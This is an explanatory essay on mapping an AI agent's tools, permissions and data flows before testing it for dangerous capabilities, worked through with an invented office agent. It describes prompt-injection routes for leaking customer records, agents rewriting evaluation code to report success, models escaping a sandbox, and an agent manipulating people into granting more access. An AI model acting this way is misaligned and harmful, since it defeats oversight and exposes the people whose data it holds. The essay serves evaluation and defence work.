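# Mapping an AI agent's tools, permissions and information flows before testing it for dangerous capabilities

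## What a dangerous-capability test measures, and what a map would add

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Developers and outside evaluators test whether agents have dangerous capabilities, meaning that they can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Before attacking an ordinary computer system, security testers usually work out what it consists of and what it connects to. Under the proposal to map first, evaluators would do the same for an AI agent, writing down its components, tools, permissions, stored data and information flows before they choose and run their tests.

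### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in software called a harness (or scaffold), which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Suppose a user asks an agent why a program keeps crashing. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to open a certain file, the harness opens it and passes back the contents, the model requests to run the program, and so on until it produces an answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The model acts on the world only through software that somebody connected, deliberately or by oversight.

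A test of an agent therefore evaluates the model and its harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) states. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues that auditors should examine the AI system, which includes the model, its prompts and any database from which it retrieves text. The paper points out that a model with no hacking skill may gain some if its standing instructions contain the manual for a piece of hacking software. The model may then no longer be safe to release, even though its weights are the same.

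### From a threat to a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor who might cause it and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human and physical constraints that remain. Those remaining constraints can change the conclusion. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

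The evaluator then turns the threat into tasks. Anthropic calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. For a dangerous task, the agent normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and every tool it called, while the outcome is the environment's final state. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the transcript, the outcome or both. The distinction matters because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

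*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise that used this arrangement. Two agents received a selection of tools and a set of tasks covering two risks in eight languages. Two judge models and human annotators then marked each whole trajectory as pass or fail. On malicious tasks, an agent failed even if it carried out only part of the harmful activity.

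Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat trials, and how they combine the results determines what they measure. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, these are 98% and 42%. A company selling a customer-service agent cares about the chance of succeeding every time. The chance of at least one success is usually more relevant to a break-in, although failed attempts may alert the defenders.

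*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should match their efforts to draw out a capability to the sophistication of the attacker they have in mind, and warns that a study with too little time may underestimate what real adversaries could do. The agent's environment can also make scores too high or too low, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases of both. Some agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success. Others ran into CAPTCHAs and pop-ups, which held down their results on web-browsing tests regardless of other improvements. Someone mapping an agent's permissions before the test could have recorded that it was able to edit the code that graded it.

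All of this concerns what a system can do. Its propensity is its tendency to show one behaviour rather than another when it is capable of both. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content but would produce it once a user had "jailbroken" it with prompts that got around its refusals. They expect propensity to be harder to test. One demonstration in any setting establishes a capability, whereas a claim about propensity needs a representative sample from a very large number of settings.

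### What an agent could do, can do and can get to

An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the agent's surroundings that lets it affect the world, such as internet access. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, illustrates the difference with a social media site. An agent may have access to the site and read posts, yet lack permission to publish. If it has permission to publish but no access to the site, it can't use that permission until someone connects it.

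Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to split the word "capability" in three:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot whose weights sit in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
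- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it is. GPT-4, in their example, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can go to a calculator and add them there.

Contextual capabilities are therefore a subset of reachable ones, which are a subset of absolute ones. The border between contextual and reachable capabilities is somewhat blurry, since the calculator was only a click away from something the system already had. The distinction is still useful because it separates capabilities that are obvious from a tool inventory from those that somebody has to work out.

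A bank and a software company might deploy the same model with different tools. The bank gives it only a tool that opens documents in one folder, while the software company gives it a command line, a web browser and the means to create cloud accounts and manage credentials. The model's absolute capabilities are the same in both places, apart from anything it learns from the two sets of instructions. But at the software company it may be able to rent itself more computing power or raise its own level of access, which Stix and colleagues see as the dangers of that kind of affordance. A test in the bank's setting would find neither ability, which would be correct for the bank but badly misleading for the software company.

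Reachable capabilities are harder to deal with. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are tiny, but if it is good enough at manipulation, it may use the terminal to persuade the researchers to give it internet access, which would make the terminal its most important affordance.

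Permissions complicate the scheme because a rule does not always prevent the agent from acting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from two companies alongside proposed systems, and found that permissions work in widely different ways. At one end of its taxonomy, nothing is known to enforce the user's policy, and the user relies on the agent's best efforts to comply. In other systems, conventional software enforces the policy, or another AI model judges compliance, with results that can vary from one occasion to the next. If only a line in the prompt stops an agent from publishing a post, publishing is still among its contextual capabilities, and only its propensity holds it back. If software blocks the request, the agent in effect no longer has that affordance.

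Sharkey and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, but cannot conclusively show that it is not. Running more trials does not remove this limit. A map does not help with absolute capabilities either, because it describes the system's surroundings. It can help a great deal with contextual capabilities. If the agent has no network connection, for example, it cannot browse, and no trials are needed to establish that. But this inference fails if the agent has a way to connect that the map misses. According to the preliminary account that CSIS relays, the OpenAI models that left their sandbox in July 2026 did so through a previously unknown vulnerability.

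### Reconnaissance in security testing

Studying a target before attacking it is a practice from computer security, where it is called reconnaissance. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines it as actively or passively gathering information that an adversary can use to plan later operations. Active scanning probes the victim's systems over the network, while other forms of reconnaissance involve no direct contact.

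Defenders borrow the practice when they test their own systems. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, divides a penetration test (an authorized attack on one's own network) into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers scan for machines and services, then compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. They usually learn something new about the network from a successful attack, so they return to discovery.

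According to NIST, passive work includes reading policies, architecture diagrams, configuration files and logs, and listening to network traffic. It carries little risk, but it is slow, and testers may miss a machine that sends nothing while they listen. Documents also record only the intended design, so reading them does not confirm that the controls were implemented properly. In active discovery, testers send queries and see which machines respond. This is quicker, but it sets off alarms and occasionally crashes systems.

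With an AI agent, the passive part would mean reading the system prompt, the tool definitions and the configuration. The active part would mean asking the agent what tools it has, calling them, and trying addresses that it supposedly cannot contact. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* (2026), from a security vendor's research group, describes reconnaissance for agents in similar terms, but from the standpoint of an outsider looking for exposed agents. Unlike that outsider, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities can often ask the developer for the documents. More importantly, the evaluator has to consider the agent as a possible intruder as well as a possible victim, so the map has to run outwards from the agent to everything it might affect. Experience with reconnaissance makes mapping first look sensible, but that experience comes from a different problem.

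### What the map would contain

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has a term, "action space", for the tools an agent has, the permissions it holds and the systems it can talk to. A map would cover that and somewhat more:

- The model and its harness: the version, the standing instructions, the limits on the loop, and what the agent remembers between sessions.
- Each tool, with the actions it makes possible. Stix and colleagues ask reviewers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which for a tool that runs arbitrary code is a tall order.
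- Each permission, and what enforces it.
- Accounts and credentials. An agent that works through an administrator's account can do what the administrator can do.
- Stored data, including things nobody meant to leave there. The log-analysis paper mentions a case in which OpenAI's model o3 tried, and failed, to find a test solution that had leaked into metadata.
- Hosting and network: where the agent's code runs and which machines it can contact, directly or through another machine.
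- Information flows, with the trust boundaries marked, meaning the lines where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees.
- The people who approve actions or can grant further access.

Much of this is hidden from users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that even software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see.

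The items are more useful when connected. For example, an office agent might read incoming email, search the company's files and send replies. Each of these is unremarkable alone, but together they form a route, which is a chain of information flows and actions by which an input or a goal could lead to a harmful outcome. A stranger could email an instruction that the agent treats as a command (an attack called prompt injection), causing it to send files outside the company. This route is a security flaw. The same map would also show whether an agent pursuing a goal of its own could send files out, but the evaluator would need a behavioural test to learn whether the model has the skill to do it. Threat modelling is the systematic listing of what could go wrong, based on a description like this one, and STRIDE is one established method.

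An evaluator would want two maps, one of the test environment and one of the deployment. Where they differ, the test score may not reflect what the agent can do in deployment.

### Three versions of the proposal

People could mean quite different things by "map first", and the same finding can support one of them while counting against another.

The strict version is that an agent must be mapped before any behavioural test. The best support for it would be a record of unmapped tests that went wrong in ways nobody could repair afterwards, for instance because the agent did damage during the test. A long run of sound results without maps would refute it, but a few would not. One objection is that making an accurate map involves querying the agent, which is a kind of behavioural test. Another is NIST's advice that testers who plan both an external and an internal test should usually do the external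 one first, because insider knowledge that a real adversary would lack makes the test less valid. That advice also applies to evaluations that simulate an uninformed outsider misusing an agent, but it applies much less when the evaluator wants to know the most that an agent could do.

In the revisable version, testers draw the map first and change it as the tests run. This applies NIST's loop between attack and discovery to agents. If this approach is right, testers who start with a map will find more in the same time than testers who start without one, and their tests will reveal connections the map had missed. The case for it would be weaker if early maps led testers to overlook routes that weren't already drawn. If testing hardly ever changed a map, the effort put into revising it would be wasted.

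The any-order version treats a map as one input among several. NIST leans this way when it writes that no one technique gives a complete picture of a system's security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does too. According to IISD's summary, it recommends layering approaches and lists threat modelling beside capability evaluations and incident reporting, without specifying an order. Evidence that mapping and testing each reveal things the other misses would support this version, but it would not rule out the revisable version, which implies the same. The two versions differ on timing, so an experiment to distinguish them would give two teams the same agent and the same tools for mapping and testing, have one team map before testing and the other afterwards, and compare the dangerous capabilities each had correctly identified by the end.

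Published trials tend to measure the quality of a list of threats, which is easier. They use precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are reported. A team could score well on both and still misjudge what the agent can do. The comparison would also have to count the mapping team's hours. NIST says a skilled assessor could need many hours just to read one system's complete security documentation.

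## How to map an agent and derive tests from the map

Security engineers have several methods for mapping a system and working out what could go wrong in it, and safety engineers have others. The methods differ in what the analyst must know beforehand and in which dangers they find. These differences are easiest to see when all the methods are applied to the same agent.

### An office agent

The agent below and all the figures about it are invented for illustration. A small company runs it to handle routine correspondence. The office manager wrote its standing instructions, and it works unattended.

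The system takes in text from three outside sources: emails from correspondents, documents that clients upload through an online form, and public web pages. It has four processes. The first is the agent itself, meaning the model and its harness. The second is a messaging service that receives email and can send emails, calendar invitations and text messages, which are the agent's three outward actions. The third is a records service that retrieves information from two private data stores, the company's files and its customer records, and passes on the clients' uploads. The fourth is a web reader that fetches pages.

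Ten data flows connect these parts:

1. Correspondents to messaging service: incoming email
2. Messaging service to correspondents: emails, invitations and text messages
3. Messaging service to agent: incoming email
4. Agent to messaging service: messages to send
5. Clients to records service: uploaded documents
6. Company files to records service
7. Customer records to records service
8. Records service to agent: files, records and uploads
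9. Websites to web reader: pages
10. Web reader to agent: the text of the pages

The analyst has left the agent's short requests for a record or a page off the map because they seem to carry nothing worth protecting. Once the agent has opened a customer record, the harness withdraws permission for text messages until the session ends. The agent keeps no memory between sessions.

### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

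Drawing those ten arrows and the parts they connect produces a data flow diagram, the starting point for STRIDE, Microsoft's threat modelling method. The name combines the initials of six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the method in four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*.

The analyst first draws the diagram as a single box with the outsiders around it, then breaks the box into processes, data stores and flows. One round of this breakdown is often enough. The analyst must also write down the security assumptions. For the office agent, these are that the harness blocks those text messages and that the web reader only reads.

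In the second step, the analyst matches each element of the diagram with the categories of threat that can affect it.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A rogue person or program passes for a legitimate one | An outsider writes to the agent under the office manager's name |
| Tampering | An attacker alters data or other resources | Someone changes a bank account number in a client's upload before the agent reads it |
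| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | The log does not show which email led the agent to send an invitation |
| Information disclosure | An attacker obtains private information | The agent attaches a company file to a reply to a stranger |
| Denial of service | An attacker makes a resource unavailable to its users | Thousands of long emails use up the agent's daily budget |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains access to protected resources | A stranger's email gets the agent to open records that the stranger could not open |

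Not every category applies to every element. An external entity, which here means an outside source of text, can be impersonated or can deny what it did, but the company has no way to stop someone tampering with it. The matching therefore produces a fixed number of checks:

| Element | Number | Categories that apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 3 | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
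| Processes | 4 | All six | 24 |
| Data stores | 2 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 6 |
| Data flows | 10 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 30 |
| Total | | | 66 |

Sixty-six checks is a lot for a small agent, and each check can lead to more than one threat. In the third step, the analyst goes through a tree of template threats for each check. The standard reference book on STRIDE has twelve such trees, some of which refer to others. The analyst uses the assumptions from the first step to decide which templates to drop. If the messaging service reliably verifies senders, for instance, the analyst can drop the threat of a forged email from the office manager. An early Microsoft tool generated the whole list of threats automatically, and its users then had to prune it, while the tool that replaced it stopped after the matching.

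The fourth step is to document the remaining threats. STRIDE has no set format for this, but Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of how an attacker proceeds and where somebody could prevent or detect the attack. A misuse case contains most of what a tester needs to write a test. For example, it might describe an outsider who can only send email and hides a request in a signature, which leads the agent to open a customer record and email it back. To test this, the tester plants a fake record, sends the email fifty times and counts how often the record arrives.

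The rogue party in STRIDE's definitions can be a program, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities can put the agent in that role and go through STRIDE's six checks again. The evaluator can ask whether the agent could pass for an employee in a text message, send something without leaving a trace in the log, or get into a data store that its account does not cover. Few of these questions can be answered from the diagram alone.

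Only six of the 66 checks concern the agent itself, the same number as for the web reader. An analyst who gave every check equal time would spend most of it on parts that any office network has. In a study with students, Scandariato and colleagues also found that STRIDE users overlooked many threats, so a long checklist does not guarantee that an analyst will find them all.

### Tracing text from source to action

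A quicker method is to look for the two things an attacker needs, a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this as source-sink analysis. Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

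Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta lists three properties, all of which the office agent has: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate externally. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any session, unless a human or another reliable check supervises it.

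The analyst lists the routes by combining each source with each private store and each outward action. One route runs from an incoming email through the customer records to an outgoing email. Another runs from a web page through the company files to a calendar invitation. Three sources, two stores and three actions give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes.

The analyst then removes the routes that permissions block. The harness blocks text messages once the agent has opened a customer record. This removes three of the 18 routes, one from each source through the customer records to a text message, and leaves 15. If the rule were only a line in the standing instructions, the analyst would have to keep all 18. The rule also expires with the session, so an agent that kept notes could read a record in one session and text it in the next.

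In Meta's example of an email assistant, a permission can break a route at any of its three points. The developer can limit the agent to email from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or require a human to approve messages to unfamiliar recipients. For the office agent, accepting email only from approved senders would remove one source and reduce the routes from 15 to 10, provided that no approved sender's account was compromised.

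Some attacks do harm without using private data. Meta mentions an attacker who makes an agent send phishing messages to its user's friends. Such an attack needs only a path from a source to an action, and the office agent has nine of those pairs. Meta also warns that satisfying its rule is not enough to protect against several other threats, including "attacker uplift", where an agent makes a malicious person more capable. Many dangerous-capability evaluations test for this uplift. This kind of tracing would not flag a user who asks an agent for help with a crime, because the user makes the request directly instead of hiding an instruction in an email.

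It is still useful to an evaluator who worries about what the agent might do on its own initiative. An agent with its own goal needs no outside source, so the evaluator can delete the first link of each route. This leaves five paths from a store to an action, three from the company files and two from the customer records.

### Checking the map against the running system

The count of 15 depends on the assumption that the web reader only reads. The analyst took this from the tool's description, which states that it fetches pages. Suppose that the reader also submits web forms. The agent then has a fourth outward action, which it can combine with three sources and two stores, so there are six more routes and the total is 21. The harness has no rule about forms. Each cell below gives the number of routes from the three outside sources:

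| Private store | Email | Calendar invitation | Text message | Web form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company files | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Customer records | 3 | 3 | blocked | 3 |

The same mistake makes the STRIDE count too low. Filling in a form sends data from the agent to the web reader and then to a website, but the analyst omitted both flows. Adding them requires six more checks, for a total of 72. A web reader that cannot fill in forms might still leak private data, because an agent that composes its own web addresses can include the data in them. This is why Meta, in its example of a travel assistant, limits web requests to addresses that the agent did not construct.

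Mistakes like this are easy to make because tool descriptions are weak evidence of what a tool does. Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or in contact with the outside world. The standard treats these labels as hints. A tool labelled read-only could still delete the user's files, so software that uses the tool must treat the label as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. By default, a tool with no labels counts as able to modify things, potentially destructive and in contact with the outside world. An analyst who had followed those defaults would have counted the web reader as an outward action from the start.

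Most tools lack even the hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools built for this standard and found such labels on only 325 (about 18%). Only 7% of the tool descriptions contained any information relevant to security. Descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) distinguishes tools whose code does something other than what the description says from tools that do what it says but have side effects it omits. The web reader with its forms could be an example of either. Errors can also make a tool look more powerful than it is, as when a tool described as searching local and cloud files searches only local ones. An evaluator who believed that description would waste time testing a route that doesn't exist.

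A tester can check the web reader by reading its code, then running it in a sandbox against a website the tester controls while recording the network traffic. If the website receives a form, the reader can submit forms. If it receives none, the tester may not have found a request that makes the reader submit one. For a firm guarantee, Model Context Protocol points to network controls or sandboxing. The company could put the reader behind a filter that lets it contact only a few approved sites, and the tester could then check the filter, which is much simpler than the agent.

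### Attack trees

An attack tree shows how the steps of an attack combine and, if the analyst has probabilities for the steps, how likely the whole attack is, whereas a list of routes presents them all as equal. The attacker's goal is at the top, and below it are the conditions for reaching it, joined by AND where the attacker needs all of them and by OR where any one is enough. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) places attack trees between listing the threats and choosing the defences.

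Take the goal of getting a customer record to an outsider. The analyst starts from the original map, without web forms, and guesses some probabilities:

- **AND: a customer record reaches an outsider**
  - **OR: the agent follows a hostile instruction**
    - from an email: 0.10
    - from a web page: 0.05
    - from an uploaded document: 0.05
  - **The agent finds the record:** 0.80
  - **OR: the record gets out**
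    - by email: 0.50
    - by calendar invitation: 0.20

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and that the attacker tries every option. If the branches are independent, the probability at an AND node is the product of the probabilities below it. At an OR node, it is one minus the chance that everything below fails:

- Hostile instruction: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.188
- Record gets out: 1 − (0.50 × 0.80) = 0.60
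- Goal: 0.188 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.09

The attack works about 9% of the time. If the agent can also send the record through web forms, which works with probability 0.50, the chance that the record gets out rises to 0.80 and the attack's overall success rate rises to 12%.

The missing branch matters far more once the company adds defenses. Suppose a human must approve every email and invitation and never makes a mistake. The attack's probability of success is then zero in the original tree. With the web form included, it is still 0.188 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 7.5%, because the form doesn't require approval.

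Independence is a strong assumption here because the same model reads the emails, web pages and uploads. If it follows a hostile instruction in one, it may well follow those in the others. In the extreme case, a model that resists the email also resists everything else, so the chance at the first OR node is 10% instead of 18.8%, and the chance of the whole attack drops from 9% to 4.8%. The second digit of such a calculation is not reliable.

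The tree also separates propensity from capability. Its first branch covers whether the agent follows a bad instruction, and the other two cover whether it would succeed if it tried. On the invented figures, an agent that tried would succeed 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the time, or 64% with web forms. Training the model to ignore hostile emails would lower the 9% but not change the 48%. The evaluator can also test each guess in the tree. For example, they can give the agent a fake record to find and replace the 0.80 with a measured rate.

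### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it on aircraft, cars and railways. Its premise is that safety depends on how the parts of a system, including people and organisations, interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to advanced models. Both follow the same four stages.

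The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. For the office, strangers might learn customers' private details, or customers might lose money to a fraud sent in the company's name. The analyst then identifies hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a customer's details being in a message addressed to an outsider. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts that somebody can control, which include the office manager and the IT administrator but not a client's computer.

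In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller is any person or program that directs something else, and it acts on a picture of the situation that feedback keeps up to date. The office manager directs the agent through the standing instructions and learns how it is doing from a weekly summary. The administrator sets the permissions. The harness controls the agent by blocking some of its actions, and gets feedback from the records service on which store an item came from. The agent directs the messaging service. None of the humans inside the company appeared in the data flow diagram, because no data flow began or ended with them. Adding them shows that the office manager relies on a summary written by the agent itself.

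Rismani and colleagues found that AI components do not always stay in one place in such a drawing. If the office manager tells staff to follow whatever calendar the agent draws up, the agent becomes a controller of people.

The third stage is a search for unsafe control actions. Mylius lists four ways in which an action can become unsafe, and the analyst tries each of them on every control action. Take the harness's block on text messages:

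- **It does not happen.** The agent texts a customer's details to an outsider.
- **It happens when it should not.** The agent cannot warn a customer about a fraud in progress.
- **It comes at the wrong time.** The agent has queued a text before the block takes effect, and the messaging service sends it afterwards.
- **It lasts for the wrong time.** The harness lifts the block while a customer's details are still in the text that the model is working on.

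In the fourth stage, the analyst works out loss scenarios, the circumstances that could bring about each unsafe action. For example, the block might fail to happen because an employee once saved a list of customers as a spreadsheet among the company files. When the agent opens it, the records service reports a company file, and the harness leaves text messages on. Both have worked as designed, but the harness still treats the agent as if it had not read customer data. The route-tracer's list already included three routes from the company files to a text message, but nothing had indicated that they could carry customer data.

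The tester can try that scenario with little effort by putting a fake customer list among the files, having a script make the same tool calls that the agent would make, and checking whether the block comes on. The test doesn't involve a model, so the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a given run.

Rismani and colleagues also describe a class of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which the system's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. If the administrator swaps in a stronger model, the data flow diagram stays the same, but the new model may be able to identify the customers from scattered invoices when the old one could not. For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, this may be the most useful part of the method, because it ties the map to a particular version of the model.

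There is little evidence for STPA in this setting. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of them is an agent with a set of office tools. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability evaluations or to check their coverage, but he bases this conclusion on one worked scenario. He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Catching those defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study was about reliability, so it provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it gives an idea of how long the method can take.

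### Apollo's questions about deployment, affordances and permissions

Apollo Research's framework is the only one of these methods that started from a concern about severe harm by AI systems. Stix and colleagues wrote it to reduce the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. They argue that researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities could cause loss of control, or at what level, so decision-makers should work on what surrounds the model, which they divide into three parts.

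The reviewer first looks at the deployment context, which combines the environment with the use. A military agent that transliterates archive documents carries different risks from one in a targeting system. The reviewer decides whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and how a failure could spread to connected systems. The office agent's context is not high-stakes, although a reviewer would want to know more if some of the customers ran power stations.

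For each affordance, the reviewer considers whether the task requires it and what each action it enables could lead to. The reviewer cuts permissions to the minimum and weighs the convenience of each against the loss of human oversight. For both affordances and permissions, the reviewer also considers whether a more advanced system could manipulate people into granting more.

Stix and colleagues demonstrate this on an email assistant much like the office agent. They remove its internet access, since the user can supply what it needs, and its permission to delete emails, since archiving is enough. They then narrow its remaining access, so that it might see only one folder of files, the current email thread, and whether a time in the calendar is free.

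Asking whether each affordance is necessary can greatly reduce the office agent's routes. If the company can do without the web reader, removing it eliminates both a source of hostile text and an outward action, which cuts the 21 routes to ten. Removing text messages would eliminate only three, because the harness already blocks the other routes that use them. Removing an affordance also removes its hidden functions, so the reviewer wouldn't need to discover that the web reader submits forms.

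But the framework is a way to limit an agent, and an evaluator needs to know which tests to run once those limits are in place. Two items on its checklist help with that. The evaluator considers which undesirable behaviours an affordance unlocks, given the system's capabilities, and whether the system can manipulate its users into giving it more access. Answering either question requires behavioural tests, so the uncertainty about capabilities that Stix and colleagues set out to avoid comes back. The question about manipulation leads directly to a test of reachable capabilities, which an analyst using the other methods would have to think of unprompted.

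Stix and colleagues state that the steps in their email example leave out the attack surface, including prompt injection, and that the checklist is not comprehensive. They recommend repeating the checklist regularly and whenever the risks change. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers more severe harm, tracing how a misaligned system that automates AI research could escape human control.

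### Does STRIDE suit agents that adapt?

Several researchers consider older security methods a poor fit for agents. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) argue that STRIDE and the attacker-centred PASTA treat the architecture as static and cover little of the behaviour that emerges as an agent reasons, remembers and plans. They prefer the MAESTRO framework, which divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents and people it interacts with.

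To try it, they built an agent that monitors a computer network and confirmed two attacks on it. In one they overloaded the agent by replaying traffic, and in the other they tampered with a log file that served as its memory. Both slowed the agent down or raised its computing load. But STRIDE has categories for both, denial of service and tampering, and an analyst who had drawn the log file as a data store would have had to check it for both. So the experiment does not show that STRIDE misses these threats. A data flow diagram does, however, show little about what happens afterwards, when an agent with a false memory keeps making bad decisions.

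The criticism applies more strongly to agents that can write and run code. The office agent has a fixed set of tools, so it makes sense to count its flows. If it could run arbitrary code, it could open connections that weren't on the map, and the analyst couldn't list every route. Model Context Protocol describes such a tool as essential to one demonstrated attack, which began with a malicious calendar entry. For agents that run code, the analyst would do better to map the sandbox around the code and work out what can get through it than to list what the code might do.

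Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) try to repair STRIDE in *ASTRIDE* by adding a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and the poisoning of an agent's context. If the analyst applied this category only to the agent itself, the office list would grow from 72 checks to 73, and the extra check is worth adding as a reminder of the most likely attack. They also automate the analysis by having three models that can interpret images each list threats from the system diagram, then having a reasoning model merge the lists. But the roughly 1,200 examples for training and testing were all synthetic, so good results on them would show that the models can reproduce the labels in artificial diagrams. They would not show whether the models could find the hidden web form, which is not in the diagram.

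Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep six categories and give each a new meaning for AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training, and information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model. These meanings are sensible additions, but using them to replace the original ones would leave out the office agent's most obvious leak, a customer record it looked up that morning, which has nothing to do with training data.

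They tested the method in a sandbox on one chatbot, which was built on the small model Llama-3-8b and received customers' emails. The mapping stage identified the emails as a critical way in. They then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they added defences. This is good evidence that the defences helped that chatbot, but much weaker evidence that the map did, because nobody tested the same chatbot without a map and a competent tester would probably have tried hostile emails anyway.

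### Choosing a method and writing the tests

The methods need different inputs, and each has its own blind spot:

| Method | What the analyst needs | What it is good at finding | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A data flow diagram and a list of assumptions | Threats to each part, including dull ones such as missing logs | The model's skill, and harm that the user asks for |
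| Source-to-action tracing | The sources, private stores and outward actions, with the permissions that software enforces | Combinations of harmless tools that make a leak possible | Harm without private data, and data stored in the wrong place |
| Attack trees | One harmful goal, the steps towards it and, for a calculation, their probabilities | The steps that matter most, and the effect of a defence | Goals nobody thought of, and steps that succeed or fail together |
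| STPA | Losses, and knowledge of who and what controls the agent | Failures of supervision in which every part works | Little in principle, but it takes a long time |
| Apollo's framework | The intended use, with all affordances and permissions | Access that the agent does not need, and access it might talk people into granting | Prompt injection and the rest of the attack surface |

An error in the inventory affects every row. No method here would have revealed the web form by itself, because the analyst would have started each one believing that the web reader was read-only. The Apollo reviewer who removed the reader would have avoided the problem by luck. Checking the tools therefore comes before choosing a method. With limited time, tracing routes is probably the best place to start, because it needs the least information and, for the office agent, it produced a list short enough to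 test in full.

The 21 routes combine three sources with the same seven paths from a store to an outward action, four from the company files and three from the customer records. A tester can also test the sources and paths separately, which takes ten tests instead of 21. For each source, the tester plants an instruction to do something harmless but unauthorised and counts how often the agent complies. For each path, the tester tells the agent outright to move a fake record along it and checks whether the record arrives at an address the tester controls. This shortcut assumes that an instruction's source doesn't affect how well the agent carries it out, so the tester should also run a few whole routes from end to end.

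An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would care mainly about the seven paths, and would have to avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability. Moving one record is also easier than causing the loss the STPA analyst named, which was fraud against the company's customers. To commit that fraud, the agent would have to pick likely victims from the records, write to each of them convincingly, and keep deceiving them when they replied.

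In the last test, the evaluator removes the web reader instead of supplying a tool, then gives the agent a task that is much easier with the web reader. The evaluator also plays the office manager, who has orders not to restore it. If the agent persuades the manager to restore it anyway, all the routes through the web reader are open again.

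## The argument for mapping first, premise by premise

The case for mapping first rests on four premises:

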